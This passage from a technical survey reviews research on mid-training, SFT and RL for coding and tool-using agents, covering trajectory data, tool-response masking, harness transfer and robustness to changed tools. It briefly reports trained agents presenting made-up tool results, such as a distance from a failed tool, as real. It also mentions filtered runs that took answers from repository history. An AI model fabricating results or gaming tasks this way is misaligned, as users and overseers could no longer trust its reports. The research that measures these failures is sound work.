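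| Without trajectories | 33B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 19.8% |
| Full blend | 33B | 57.9% | 56.8% | 20.1% |
| None | 100B | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without trajectories | 100B | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Full blend | 100B | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

A hundred billion tokens of repositories, pull requests and other mostly human-made material barely changed scores on SWE-bench Verified and the multilingual version. Adding trajectories to the mid-training blend raised scores after the longer SFT by 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.5 on the multilingual version and 6.6 on Terminal-Bench. On the multilingual test, the model trained on the full blend with short SFT scored almost the same as the one trained on the blend without trajectories with long SFT, so about 10 billion tokens of trajectories in mid-training helped about as much as 67 billion extra tokens of SFT. The trajectories helped less than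 the extra SFT on SWE-bench Verified.

NVIDIA trained each version only once, and Terminal-Bench has just 89 tasks. The researchers attribute differences of one or two points to chance, so a three-point gain on one benchmark would not be very convincing. But trajectories raised scores on all three benchmarks after full SFT, and they also helped in every other harness the researchers tried.

These trajectories, more than a million attempts at about 500,000 distinct requests, were left over from NVIDIA's SFT data. The team removed runs that found the answer in the repository's later history or on the internet, as well as unfinished runs and repetitive loops. This filtering removed only about 1% of the attempts in an early snapshot. Leftover trajectories can evidently still be valuable, although nobody compared them with an equal amount of better ones.

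### How large a share to give them

Singhal and colleagues keep trajectories between 10% and 15% of the blend, though a larger share might help more if a tenth produced most of the gain. They worry that a blend made mostly of trajectories would amount to a very long SFT stage, which could make later RL less effective. They also want the model to learn the other abilities that natural data teaches.

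One such ability is tracking a file through many edits. The LoCoDiff test gives a model the complete edit history of a file and asks for its final contents. NVIDIA's model reproduced none of the 198 files exactly before mid-training and 26.8% of them after 500 billion tokens. Edit histories caused most of the improvement. In a separate pair of 10-billion-token runs, the model scored 29.8% after training on a blend that was half edit histories and 1.3% after training on a blend without them.

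However, better scores on LoCoDiff or bits-per-byte, a measure of how well a model predicts held-out text, did not reliably predict better agents. *IQuest-Q1* tracks progress during mid-training with bits-per-byte on held-out trajectories and tests of separate abilities. Singhal and colleagues found such measures useful for monitoring but not good enough for choosing a recipe. They judged each blend by putting the model through SFT, and the extra training this requires may help explain why developers compare so few blends.

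The NVIDIA team did not report a run with 20% or 50% trajectories, so 10% is a precaution, not a measured optimum. The team has since expanded its trajectory collection to about 90 billion tokens and plans to use more. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that trajectories also made up 10% of the blend for NVIDIA's released model.

*SPT* (2026) provides some evidence of an upper limit on the share of agent data. It tests mid-training on "skills", which are descriptions of reusable workflows. At a fixed number of tokens, scores on agent tasks fell rapidly once skill data exceeded half the mixture, while general scores changed only gradually. General data was therefore improving agent performance as well as preserving other abilities. Skill descriptions aren't rollouts, so the best share may differ for rollouts, but a corpus of only agent data looks like a poor choice.

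### More tokens and a larger model

NVIDIA extended the full blend to 500 billion tokens, starting from a version of the model that could already handle long inputs. After identical full SFT, the scores in percent were:

| Mid-training tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 100B | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
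| 200B | 64.3 | 59.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| 300B | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 24.9 |
| 500B | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

SWE-bench Pro is a harder test with longer tasks. Most of the gains on it and on SWE-bench Verified came in the first 100 billion tokens. The multilingual score kept rising, though slowly after 300 billion. Repetition is unlikely to explain the plateaus, because even by the end the model had trained on most natural sources about once and on the trajectories 1.3 times.

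Every kind of data increased at the same time, with trajectories growing from about 10 billion tokens to 50 billion. The experiment therefore can't show whether the multilingual gains came from more trajectories or from more code in other languages.

Mid-training also made the agent less likely to run out of context. Without it, 4.1% of attempts on SWE-bench Pro failed because the agent filled its 256,000-token context window. After mid-training on 500 billion tokens, 0.6% failed this way.

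The results on NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model were more mixed:

| Benchmark | No mid-training | 65B tokens | 280B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.9% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.0% | 68.2% | 67.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.9% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE | 11.7% | 13.5% | 15.7% |
| BrowseComp | 61.8% | 61.8% | 64.8% |

The four-point gain on DeepSWE is the best result, since that benchmark is the hardest and leaves the most room to improve. But SWE-bench Multilingual, which had improved most on the smaller model, fell by 1.1 points, and SWE-bench Pro fell by 2.1. Singhal and colleagues don't consider these declines consistent, because both scores were level or slightly higher after the shorter SFT. That is reasonable for the multilingual test, but the drop on SWE-bench Pro deserves more attention because it appeared at both token counts and ended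 up about twice the one-point variation they expect between runs.

NVIDIA also trained the larger model at a fifth of the smaller one's learning rate to protect its general abilities, which may have limited what it learned from the blend. NVIDIA did not repeat the experiment without trajectories on the larger model, so the evidence that trajectories cause most of the gain comes from the smaller one.

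### When added trajectories make an agent worse

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MidTool*, studied general tool use, where an agent has to call unfamiliar services correctly instead of repairing a repository. Their 20.3-billion-token corpus has three parts:

- 10.8 billion tokens of web pages, PDFs and code, filtered for technical content.
- 7.7 billion tokens of questions and trajectories that a Qwen3 model wrote from those documents. For example, it turned a guide to installing the networking program OpenVPN into a question about one setting and a trajectory in which an agent installs the program.
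- 1.8 billion tokens of trajectories that don't start from documents. GPT-5 models wrote many of them from the definitions of real tools. The rest came from rollouts in synthetic environments and an existing NVIDIA dataset.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different parts of the corpus and then applied the same SFT. They also tried about 20 billion tokens of Dolmino, a general mid-training corpus. The token counts for the partial mixtures below are sums of their parts:

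| Mid-training data | Tokens | BFCL | tau2-Bench, pass@1 | MCP-Universe, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.7% | 8.5% | 13.2 |
| Dolmino | 20B | 43.1% | 7.4% | 5.4 |
| Documents and code | 10.8B | 42.3% | 7.3% | 12.2 |
| Documents, code and tool-based trajectories | 12.6B | 47.6% | 4.2% | 6.8 |
| Documents, code and document-based examples | 18.5B | 44.7% | 9.0% | 8.5 |
| Full corpus | 20.3B | 50.3% | 12.2% | 18.7 |

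Compared with no mid-training, the tool-based trajectories raised the function-calling score by 7.9 points but roughly halved the scores on tau2-Bench and MCP-Universe. With the document-based examples added, all three scores were well above those without mid-training.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as a difference between execution and grounding. Tool-based trajectories train execution, which means writing exact calls when the model is given the tool's definition. Document-based examples train grounding, which means working out from messy text what a tool does and which values it needs. BFCL tests execution, while the other two benchmarks also require grounding.

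The number of messages the assistant sends for each user message may matter too. Tool-based trajectories average 4.0 messages from the user and 3.8 from the assistant, so the assistant typically replies once and waits. Document-based ones average five to seven assistant messages for about three from the user. A model trained mainly on tool-based trajectories might stop too early to wait for the user in a task that needs several actions in a row. The researchers didn't test this, but they could by lengthening those trajectories.

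The unequal token counts weaken the comparison between partial mixtures, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, but the difference in tokens can't easily explain why some mixtures did worse than no mid-training. The MCP-Universe results raise a more serious doubt. Every partial mixture lowered the score there and Dolmino lowered it most, so the decline is not specific to tool-based trajectories. Every version of the model also completed very few of these tasks (1.7% without mid-training and 5.0% with the full corpus), so a handful of tasks can change the comparison.

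General practice with tools did not teach the small model to search the web. Every version, including those trained on the full corpus and those that also had RL, scored zero on MCP-Universe's web-search tasks.

### Turning trajectories into exercises

Developers can also use a trajectory without training the model to imitate the agent in it. Peng and colleagues turned trajectories into questions about their contents. Some questions require the model to find one exact passage among many similar ones, and others require it to combine facts from distant steps. Others test whether it can follow changes to a file. In the leap-year example, such a question might be what dates.py contained after step 3, before the agent corrected its careless edit. A program can check the answer by replaying the edits.

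Their comparison held the mid-training budget constant, with 30 billion tokens of shared background text and 10 billion of the data under test. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after the same SFT. FinSearchComp is a test of financial research:

| Data under test | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FinSearchComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 42.1% | 24.2% | 35.1% |
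| Search trajectories | 50.3% | 31.4% | 40.1% |
| Coding trajectories | 52.4% | 34.4% | 39.5% |
| Both | 53.6% | 35.9% | 40.9% |
| Exercises made from trajectories | 54.4% | 36.4% | 43.5% |

The exercises beat the raw trajectories on all three tests, but by less than a point on the two coding ones. More surprisingly, search trajectories gave 8.1 of the 11.5 points that both kinds together gained on SWE-bench Verified, although searching the web has little to do with editing a Python project. The shared background text, which includes code and whole repositories, may have supplied much of the gain, or the model may have benefited from practice with very long inputs. A version trained on the background text alone would settle this, but Peng and colleagues don't report one.

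They report a control that other studies lack. They left out mid-training and put the exercises into SFT instead, replacing 30% of the usual data so that the total stayed the same. This raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 24.2% to 31.1%. Better SFT data therefore produced more than half of the gain from 40 billion tokens of mid-training, without adding any tokens to SFT.

### Why interaction patterns need domain knowledge

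An agent needs to know both how to carry out a task and the facts the task depends on. A trajectory of the leap-year fix can teach a model to search before editing and to return to the file when a test fails, but if the model doesn't know which years are leap years, it will make another wrong edit. A model that has only read calendar code may write the correct rule at once, then stop without running the tests and miss a second function that still rejects the date.

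Each kind of data helps more when the model already has the ability that the other kind teaches. As a rough illustration, suppose a model must both handle the interaction properly and know the right fix, and it does each in half of its attempts, independently. It succeeds 25% of the time. Raising its knowledge to 80% brings success to 40%, a gain of 15 points. If it already handled the interaction properly 80% of the time, the same improvement in knowledge would raise success from 40% to 64%, a gain of 24 points.

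This fits MidTool's results on tau2-Bench. Compared with training on documents and code alone, adding tool-based trajectories lowered the score by 3.1 points and adding document-based examples raised it by 1.7, but adding both raised it by 4.9. Trajectories also carry knowledge, because they contain the files the agent read and the fixes it wrote. This explains the seemingly conflicting result in *daVinci-Dev*, where pull requests added less after better SFT. The strong SFT set taught both knowledge and skills, which left less for the pull requests to add.

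Developers have mostly responded by combining these kinds of data. *Youtu-LLM* pairs exercises in single skills, such as writing a patch once the faulty file is known, with complete trajectories. *IQuest-Q1* builds tasks from ordinary documents for the same purpose and uses selected trajectories as examples of realistic interaction.

Agent data also needs to be mixed with other data during SFT. *ZGCM-1* reports that a model trained only on agent data at that stage became worse at interacting, while adding general instruction data produced substantially better agents. The paper attributes the improvement to practice in reasoning step by step and following precise constraints.

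## How real and how varied tool feedback has to be

Recorded rollouts helped more per token than any other software data, but they are hard to produce because each task needs a working copy of a project. Developers could cover far more tasks if some of the tool responses in a recording were missing or invented. The experiments suggest that a model can learn a lot without running code if it reads real files and its reasoning responds to what it read. Variety seems more necessary than running code, because a model's accuracy can fall sharply when the tools, the user's wording or the other party in a conversation differ from those in training, whether the model learned by imitation or by RL.

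### Reading code without running it

*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a coding agent can learn from a teacher that never runs the program. The teacher, a Qwen3 coding model with 480 billion parameters, worked in the same generic container for every task. It could search folders, open files and edit them, but the project's dependencies were missing and the teacher was told not to run Python or the tests. In the leap-year bug fix, the first three steps would look the same as before. But the teacher could not run the test that failed at step 4, so the careless edit would remain unless the teacher spotted it by reading the code.

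The tool responses in these recordings are therefore real, but they show only the contents of files, not the results of running code. The team discarded the 35% of rollouts in which the teacher ignored the ban and tried to run something. For the SWE-ZERO set, it kept 300,000 trajectories, two for each of 150,000 pull requests, without testing whether the fixes worked. The SWE-HERO set has 13,000 trajectories from full containers with working tests, including some failed attempts.

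The team then trained Qwen2.5-Coder models by SFT on one set, the other, or both in turn. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| SFT data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 trajectories with execution | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| 300,000 trajectories without execution | 57.5% | not reported here |
| Without execution, then with it | 62.2% | 44.1% |

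Adding the second stage also raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 52.7% and the 14-billion-parameter model from 54.5% to 60.8%. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the execution-free stage is a critical prerequisite. That conclusion is too strong, because the two-stage model trained on 24 times as many trajectories as the model that skipped the first stage. A fair test would compare 300,000 trajectories without execution against 300,000 with it, but nobody had that many with execution, which is why the method was developed.

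Execution looks very valuable per trajectory. Training on the 13,000 executed trajectories came within two points of training on the 300,000 others on SWE-bench Verified, with roughly 7% as many tokens. The larger set seems to have contributed breadth, since it raised the multilingual score by 13.3 points even though all of its tasks were in Python.

The finished 32-billion-parameter student could fix bugs by reading code almost as well as its teacher, but it gained less than half as much from being able to test its work. The researchers scored several models with and without the ban on running code. Lifting the ban raised the teacher's score from 59.4% to 69.6% and the student's from 57.7% to 62.2%. Training on more executed trajectories would be the obvious next step.

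### Tool calls added to finished reasoning

A recording can also contain tool calls that no agent decided to make. ReTool's training data for mathematics started as long written solutions, and its developers replaced some of the harder steps with a piece of code and its output. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, call such data "stitched" and compared it with complete trajectories from agents that really used tools. They applied SFT with each dataset to the same two models and tested them on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students:

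| Model and SFT data | Average score | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stitched | 5.2% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, real trajectories | 18.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, stitched | 3.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, real trajectories | 29.8% | 72.9% |

The results on the 2024 competition were similar. Yu and colleagues think that a model learns from stitched data how to call a tool, but not when or why to call it, or what to do after a failed call. This makes sense because the text around each call came from a solution that didn't need the tool, so the tool's output could be accurate and still have no influence on the text that followed.

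The gaps are too large to be chance, but stitching may not account for all of them. The two datasets came from different projects, so the problems, the teacher and the quality of the reasoning may differ too. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores before SFT, so it doesn't show whether the stitched data taught them very little or damaged what they already knew. A much cleaner test would compare the real trajectories with tool-free solutions to the same problems that had calls stitched in.

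### Working backwards from a finished repository

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, combined real tool responses with an invented agent. They took about 300,000 finished GitHub repositories and had a Qwen3 model write an account of how each one might have been built. In each account, a simulated lead agent plans the project and assigns each file to a simulated assistant, which reads related files before writing its own. The model would otherwise make up what those files contain, so they replaced the result of every simulated read with the real file, and the code in every simulated write with the real code.

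There was still no original reasoning to copy. To improve the generated reasoning, the researchers sampled two alternatives for each step and kept one only if it made the repository's real code, $x$, more probable. They were searching for the reasoning $z$ that maximises $\log p(x \mid z)$. Three rounds of this more than doubled the length of the assistants' reasoning about each file.

They then trained Llama-3-8B on 20 billion tokens, of which 12% was either the raw repositories or the trajectories built from them. On APTBench, the test of agent skills in models before post-training, the model trained on raw code scored 29.0%, compared with 30.1% for the trajectories and 29.7% for the trajectories with improved reasoning. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the scores were 34.8%, 36.6% and 37.2% in the same order, so the model trained on improved reasoning solved four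 more problems than the one trained on raw code.

These gains are small, and no experiment tested the models as live agents. Holding the token budget fixed was a sound choice, since a trajectory is about two and a half times as long as the repository it came from. But the method suffers fully from the problem of hindsight. Every file is correct on the first try, no test ever fails, and the search rewards reasoning that leads straight to code whose final form was already known. A model trained on these trajectories practices planning and checking dependencies but gets no practice in discovering its own mistakes.

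Some developers leave out the real files too. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes whole trajectories, including the tool responses, from a few successful examples and a tool specification. This costs little and needs no environment, but the simulator can be wrong without anyone noticing. In the leap-year example, it might report that all tests pass after the careless edit, and the student would learn to stop there.

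Nearly all of AgentFounder's measured improvement came from invented, unexecuted plans and reasoning, but these included no claims about what a tool had returned. Leaving out a tool response seems safer than inventing one, and a modest number of executed trajectories can then teach the model to use test results.

### Whether to predict what the tools return

Even when the responses are real, developers have to decide whether the model should learn to predict them. Zeng and colleagues masked them, so their model wasn't trained to predict them. Meta's FAIR CodeGen team trained Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters released in 2025, to predict them. The team mid-trained it on recordings from agents in containers and from a Python interpreter. The interpreter recordings show how a program's variables change line by line. For the leap-year bug, such a recording might show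 the careless edit running on February 2023, and the model would have to predict that the number of days becomes 29. A model that is good at this might notice the mistake before running any test.

After SFT and extensive RL, Code World Model solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified using extra computation at test time. That was a strong result for a model of its size, but it is weak evidence of how much predicting tool responses helped, because RL and the extra computation also contributed.

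In NVIDIA's direct test, described earlier, training on tool responses instead cut the score on SWE-bench Verified from 37.8% to 27.5%. The chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts also fell, from 53.0% to 41.6%, so lower consistency alone doesn't explain the drop. Singhal and colleagues suggest that file dumps, test logs and error messages are long and noisy, and that predicting them may use up capacity the model needs to learn its own actions.

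The two results are easier to reconcile if only some tool responses are worth predicting. Once the model has dates.py and the edit in its context, the failing test follows from them, and predicting it requires understanding the code. But when the model opens dates.py for the first time, nothing in its context determines what the file contains, so the loss penalises it for thousands of tokens it could not have predicted. Interpreter recordings consist largely of responses that follow from the context, while ordinary agent trajectories contain a great deal of unpredictable text.

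NVIDIA's own recipe fits this explanation. It masks tool responses in trajectories, but it also trains the model to write out a file's final state after a series of edits, and the preceding text fully determines that state. The recipe also includes raw system logs, with 120 lines of context followed by 16 lines to predict, so the researchers were evidently willing to have the model predict an environment's output in some cases. Their experiment compared masking all tool responses with masking none. Masking only the unpredictable ones might have worked better than either.

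The size of the masking gap probably also depends on the later training. NVIDIA ran its masking test with an early SFT recipe, and even the better model scored only 37.8%. With the later recipe, a model with the same amount of mid-training reached 63.5%. In *daVinci-Dev*, differences from mid-training shrank after stronger SFT, and the masking gap might shrink too. *daVinci-Dev* also trained on every token during mid-training and still improved its models, though it had no masked version for comparison. For now, masking is the safer default for ordinary trajectories.

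### When the deployed tools differ from the training tools

Recordings and training environments both cover a particular set of tools, but real tools change. In a July study from Nanjing University, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when tools change. They call this setting OpenAgent and sort the changes into four kinds: changes to the user's query, the agent's available actions, the observations that tools return, or the whole subject area.

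They built 12 tools that look up coordinates, telephone numbers, districts, distances and ticket prices for places in Beijing. Random strings replaced the real names and numbers, so a model could not answer from memory. A question might give a telephone number and ask for the location, which takes two calls because no tool goes directly from one to the other. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 such examples, once with SFT and once with GRPO, using comparable compute, and tested it on 880 new questions.

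The untrained model answered 29.3% correctly. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, with the change in points from the undisturbed test in brackets. Where the researchers disturbed several tools one at a time, the figure is the average:

| Change at test time | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| **Query:** reworded or made vaguer | 78.3% (−4.0) | 74.8% (−16.6) |
| **Query:** buried in irrelevant text | 75.2% (−7.0) | 61.0% (−30.3) |
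| **Action:** a tool gets a random name | 65.2% (−17.1) | 86.0% (−5.3) |
| **Action:** a familiar name now does something else | 49.8% (−32.5) | 68.7% (−22.7) |
| **Action:** tools must run in the reverse order | 39.7% (−42.6) | 43.6% (−47.7) |
| **Observation:** a tool returns an error | 55.3% (−27.0) | 67.7% (−23.6) |
| **Observation:** a tool returns nothing | 55.2% (−27.0) | 62.5% (−28.9) |
| **Observation:** an error names the tool to use instead | 57.3% (−24.9) | 89.1% (−2.2) |
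| **Domain:** medical registration instead of places | 59.2% (−23.1) | 87.8% (−3.5) |

Many of these changes affect a single tool, but the scores cover all the questions, including those that don't need it. The losses on questions that do need the tool must therefore be larger than those in the table.

Lv and colleagues describe the SFT model as anchored to tool names. It associated questions about ticket prices with a certain name and kept calling that name after the description had changed. The RL model made better use of the descriptions and coped well with new names and a new subject. It also followed instructions in error messages. When the distance tool returned an error message stating that "mode=3" was now required, the RL model called it again with that value. In the researchers' example, the SFT model made up an explanation of the new mode and looked up an unrelated telephone number.

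However, the RL model handled changes in the user's wording much worse than the SFT model did. Adding irrelevant text around the question lowered the RL model's score by 30 points and the SFT model's by 7, so the RL model fell behind despite starting nine points ahead. The researchers give this less attention than RL's advantages, but an agent will encounter rambling requests far more often than tools with scrambled names. The larger drop may be because the model's own actions are the only source of variety in RL. They produce many different tool responses, but the questions come from a fixed set. That can't be the full explanation, because the RL model did generalise to a medical domain that its RL training didn't include.

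Longer training also made the RL model more specialised. At step 40, its accuracy was about 6 points lower on the familiar-name trap than on the normal test, and by step 280 the gap had grown to 23 points. Its accuracy on the trap still rose from 48% to 69% over that period, but its accuracy on the normal test rose faster.

Neither model learned to refuse when a necessary tool failed and no substitute existed. The SFT model refused to answer only 0.2% of the time in these cases, compared with 12.2% for the model before training. For example, it would report a distance of 10,343.2 metres as though the tool had worked. The RL model usually acknowledged the failure, but then sometimes said it would assume 10,000 metres. Its training rewarded only correct answers, and every question had one, so refusing never earned a reward.

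The comparison is partly unfair to imitation. Every tool worked as expected in the demonstrations, while the RL environment returned basic error codes whenever the model made a bad call. The SFT model had therefore seen almost no failures, and it may ignore them because of which demonstrations were chosen rather than because it learned by imitation. The researchers' remedy, which adds disturbed trajectories to SFT, supports this reading.

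The study also tested only one small model and one family of questions. But the researchers repeated part of the study with a live service that returns real driving distances and found the same pattern, so the invented tool responses did not cause it.

### Moving between harnesses

A coding agent meets a version of this problem whenever someone runs the same task in a different harness. NVIDIA tested its 30-billion-parameter model in six harnesses, after 100 billion tokens of mid-training and the longer SFT. The last column gives each harness's share of the trajectories in an early version of the mid-training data:

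| Harness | No mid-training | Without trajectories | Full blend | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% | 14.0% |
| OpenCode | 52.0% | 50.1% | 63.1% | 5.2% |
| Codex | 42.1% | 45.9% | 61.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 50.7% | 60.9% | 1.3% |
| Pi | 45.7% | 48.8% | 59.9% | none labelled |
| Hermes | 43.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% | none labelled |
| Average | 48.1% | 49.9% | 59.8% | |

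Mid-training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 11.6 points on average, and 9.9 of those points came from the trajectories. Before mid-training, the choice of harness could change the score by almost 18 points. Afterwards, five of the six harnesses gave scores within four points of each other. NVIDIA's main results come from OpenHands, where the gain was smallest, so they understate the benefit with other harnesses.

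Practice in many harnesses may explain this result, but so may the larger number of trajectories. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two effects, because they never trained a version on the same number of trajectories from a single harness. Their full collection covers more than ten harnesses. They chose this variety because the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next had found that trajectories from one harness transfer poorly to others.

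The model seems to have learned something that carries over to harnesses it had seldom or never used. Its score in Claude Code rose by almost 15 points, although that harness supplied only about one in 75 trajectories (see the last column), and its score in Pi rose by 14, although no trajectories are labeled as Pi. These gains don't show that variety was necessary, and some trajectories with a generic or unknown label could have come from Pi or Hermes.

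The larger NVIDIA model also gained an average of 8.6 points across five harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, and 6.8 points on Terminal-Bench. These gains were measured after the shorter SFT, and some of the improvement might disappear after the longer one.

### RL against a partner that never changes

RL removes the mismatch between a teacher's histories and the student's own, but the student can still become too well adapted to the environment it practises in. The risk is greatest when that environment includes another agent, such as a simulated customer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, an August study from ByteDance, measured the difference:

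$$\Delta_{\text{mismatch}} = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{deploy}}$$

$J_{\text{train}}$ is the model's average reward with the partner it trained against, and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is its average reward with new partners. One test is a bargaining game in which two agents divide books, hats and balls. Each agent has its own private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The usual approach trains one agent while its partner stays frozen. The paper's method, Isolated Bilateral RL, trains both at once, with separate rewards and updates. Each agent also plays some games against older versions of its partner, which makes training more stable.

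The table shows how often the trained agent reached an agreement over 1,000 new scenarios:

| Model and training partner | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, frozen Qwen model of the same size | 86.5% | 43.1% | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| 9B, frozen Qwen model of the same size | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| 9B, frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | same as training | 46.2% |
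| 9B, partner that also learns | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |

The 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded half as often when paired with GLM-5.2. It had learned to bargain with one model, and much of that skill did not transfer. Training with a stronger frozen partner, DeepSeek, reduced the problem, and that agent did just as well with GLM-5.2. Training both sides gave the best results with new partners, although the resulting agent also did considerably worse against a copy of itself.

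In a second test, the agents had to persuade simulated car buyers to accept a follow-up contact. A 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded with 62.8% of new customers after SFT alone, 84.6% after RL against a frozen DeepSeek customer model, and 89.6% when the customer model learned as well. RL against a pool of three frozen customer models should have offered more variety than RL against one, but the agent reached only 64.2%, hardly better than with SFT alone.

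Wang and colleagues contrast these tasks with mathematics and code execution, where the environment follows fixed rules and doesn't respond strategically. A test suite doesn't adapt to counter an agent's bug fixes, so training in a fixed environment is less of a problem for coding agents. The result matters more for agents that practise customer service with a simulated user. The failure of the three-model pool suggests that adding more simulated users won't necessarily prepare these agents for real users.

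## Which capabilities each stage adds

A finished agent's score reflects everything it learned in pre-training, mid-training, SFT and RL. It is hard to tell which skills came from which stage, because an ordinary pre-training corpus is so large that nobody knows what the model could already do. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on data they generated themselves.

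### Word problems of known difficulty

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. A problem might give facts about the animals in several zoos and ask how many live in one of them. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in the solution, and the same calculation could appear in another setting, such as schools. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

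In the main experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the resulting model could solve nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO separately on four difficulty ranges, using 200,000 samples for each run: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, and 17 to 20.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, so it only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On problems with more than 10 operations, RL training on 11 to 14 operations always raised pass@128, by as much as 42%. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had not trained on and had almost never solved before. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard, as one would expect of GRPO, which needs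 both successes and failures to learn.

Another experiment tested whether RL can carry a skill into a new setting. Pre-training included problems of every length in one setting but only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. The researchers varied how common the second setting was, then ran RL on equal numbers of problems from both. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, the model failed to learn it. At 1%, it learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations there.

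Both results suggest that training on text supplies the basic skills and RL combines them into longer solutions. In a separate test with a fixed compute budget, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone on the hardest problems.

However, word problems leave out most of what makes an agent's work difficult. The question contains every number the model needs, and nothing the model writes changes the problem or produces a tool response. The experiments therefore can't show which stage teaches a model to look for missing information, react to a failed test or decide that it has finished. The difficulty of agent tasks is also much harder to measure, because a bug that takes four steps to fix may be harder than one that takes twelve.

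The 1% threshold is unlikely to carry over either. Jiang and colleagues' MidTool corpus contains 2.6 million different tool names, too many for each to make up 1% of the tokens. An agent has to learn something more general about tools, and these experiments don't measure how much data that takes.

### Tool use with and without each stage

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with real agents. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in four ways: SFT alone, SFT then RL, mid-training then SFT, and mid-training then SFT then RL. RL used about 33,000 attempts in 526 synthetic tool environments.

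In the table, the last column shows the score each model would have reached if the separate gains from RL and mid-training had simply added up. BFCL and tau2-Bench scores are percentages, and tau2-Bench is pass@1:

| Test and model | SFT only | RL added | Mid-training added | Both added | Sum of separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-Bench, 4B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| tau2-Bench, 8B | 10.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
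| BFCL, 4B | 39.7 | 39.5 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| BFCL, 8B | 47.6 | 45.8 | 51.1 | 55.1 | 49.3 |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 13.2 | 14.5 | 18.7 | 23.8 | 20.0 |
| MCP-Universe, 8B | 15.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 25.2 | 18.3 |

On tau2-Bench, the gains from mid-training and RL roughly multiplied for the 4-billion-parameter model. RL alone raised its score by a factor of 1.53 and mid-training alone by 1.43. Multiplying these factors predicts a score of 18.7% with both stages, and the model reached 20.0%. For the larger model, the gains were only additive, and its score was below the 24.9% that multiplying would have predicted.

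On BFCL and MCP-Universe, RL helped little unless the model had first gone through mid-training. RL alone lowered the BFCL score by 0.2 and 1.8 points at the two model sizes, but after mid-training it raised the score by 3.9 and 4.0 points. On MCP-Universe, mid-training increased the gain from RL from 1.3 to 5.1 points for the smaller model and from 0.5 to 7.3 points for the larger one.

Without mid-training, RL improved BFCL scores on conversations with several turns, from 15.5% to 19.0% for the smaller model and from 25.3% to 29.3% for the larger. But it lowered the larger model's score on the simpler "live" set of single requests from 51.2% to 39.6%. After mid-training, RL left that score almost unchanged.

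Averages make the benefits look broader than they were. On tau2-Bench, the smaller model's gain from combining mid-training and RL came mainly from the retail tasks, where the four scores were 9.4%, 18.2%, 20.8% and 33.6%. On the airline tasks, the full pipeline scored 20.0%, below the 31.0% for RL without mid-training. Going by its pass rates on MCP-Universe, the smaller model completed 3 of 179 tasks after SFT, 4 with RL, 9 with mid-training and 18 with both. Fifteen of those 18 were in financial analysis. The stages probably reinforce each other, but the size of the effect depends on a few kinds of task.

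The zero scores on web search are the clearest case where neither stage helped. Jiang and colleagues observed that the models could call the search tool but didn't always base their answers on what it returned. They saw a similar pattern in a small trial that put Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, through the same text-only mid-training and tested it on visual tools. The model learned to operate the tools without learning much about using the results. The share of successful tool calls rose from 58.6% to 72.3%, but the overall score rose only from 5.7% to 6.6%.

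The failure at web search is probably a limit of the corpus, since AgentFounder's mid-training on research questions did improve it.

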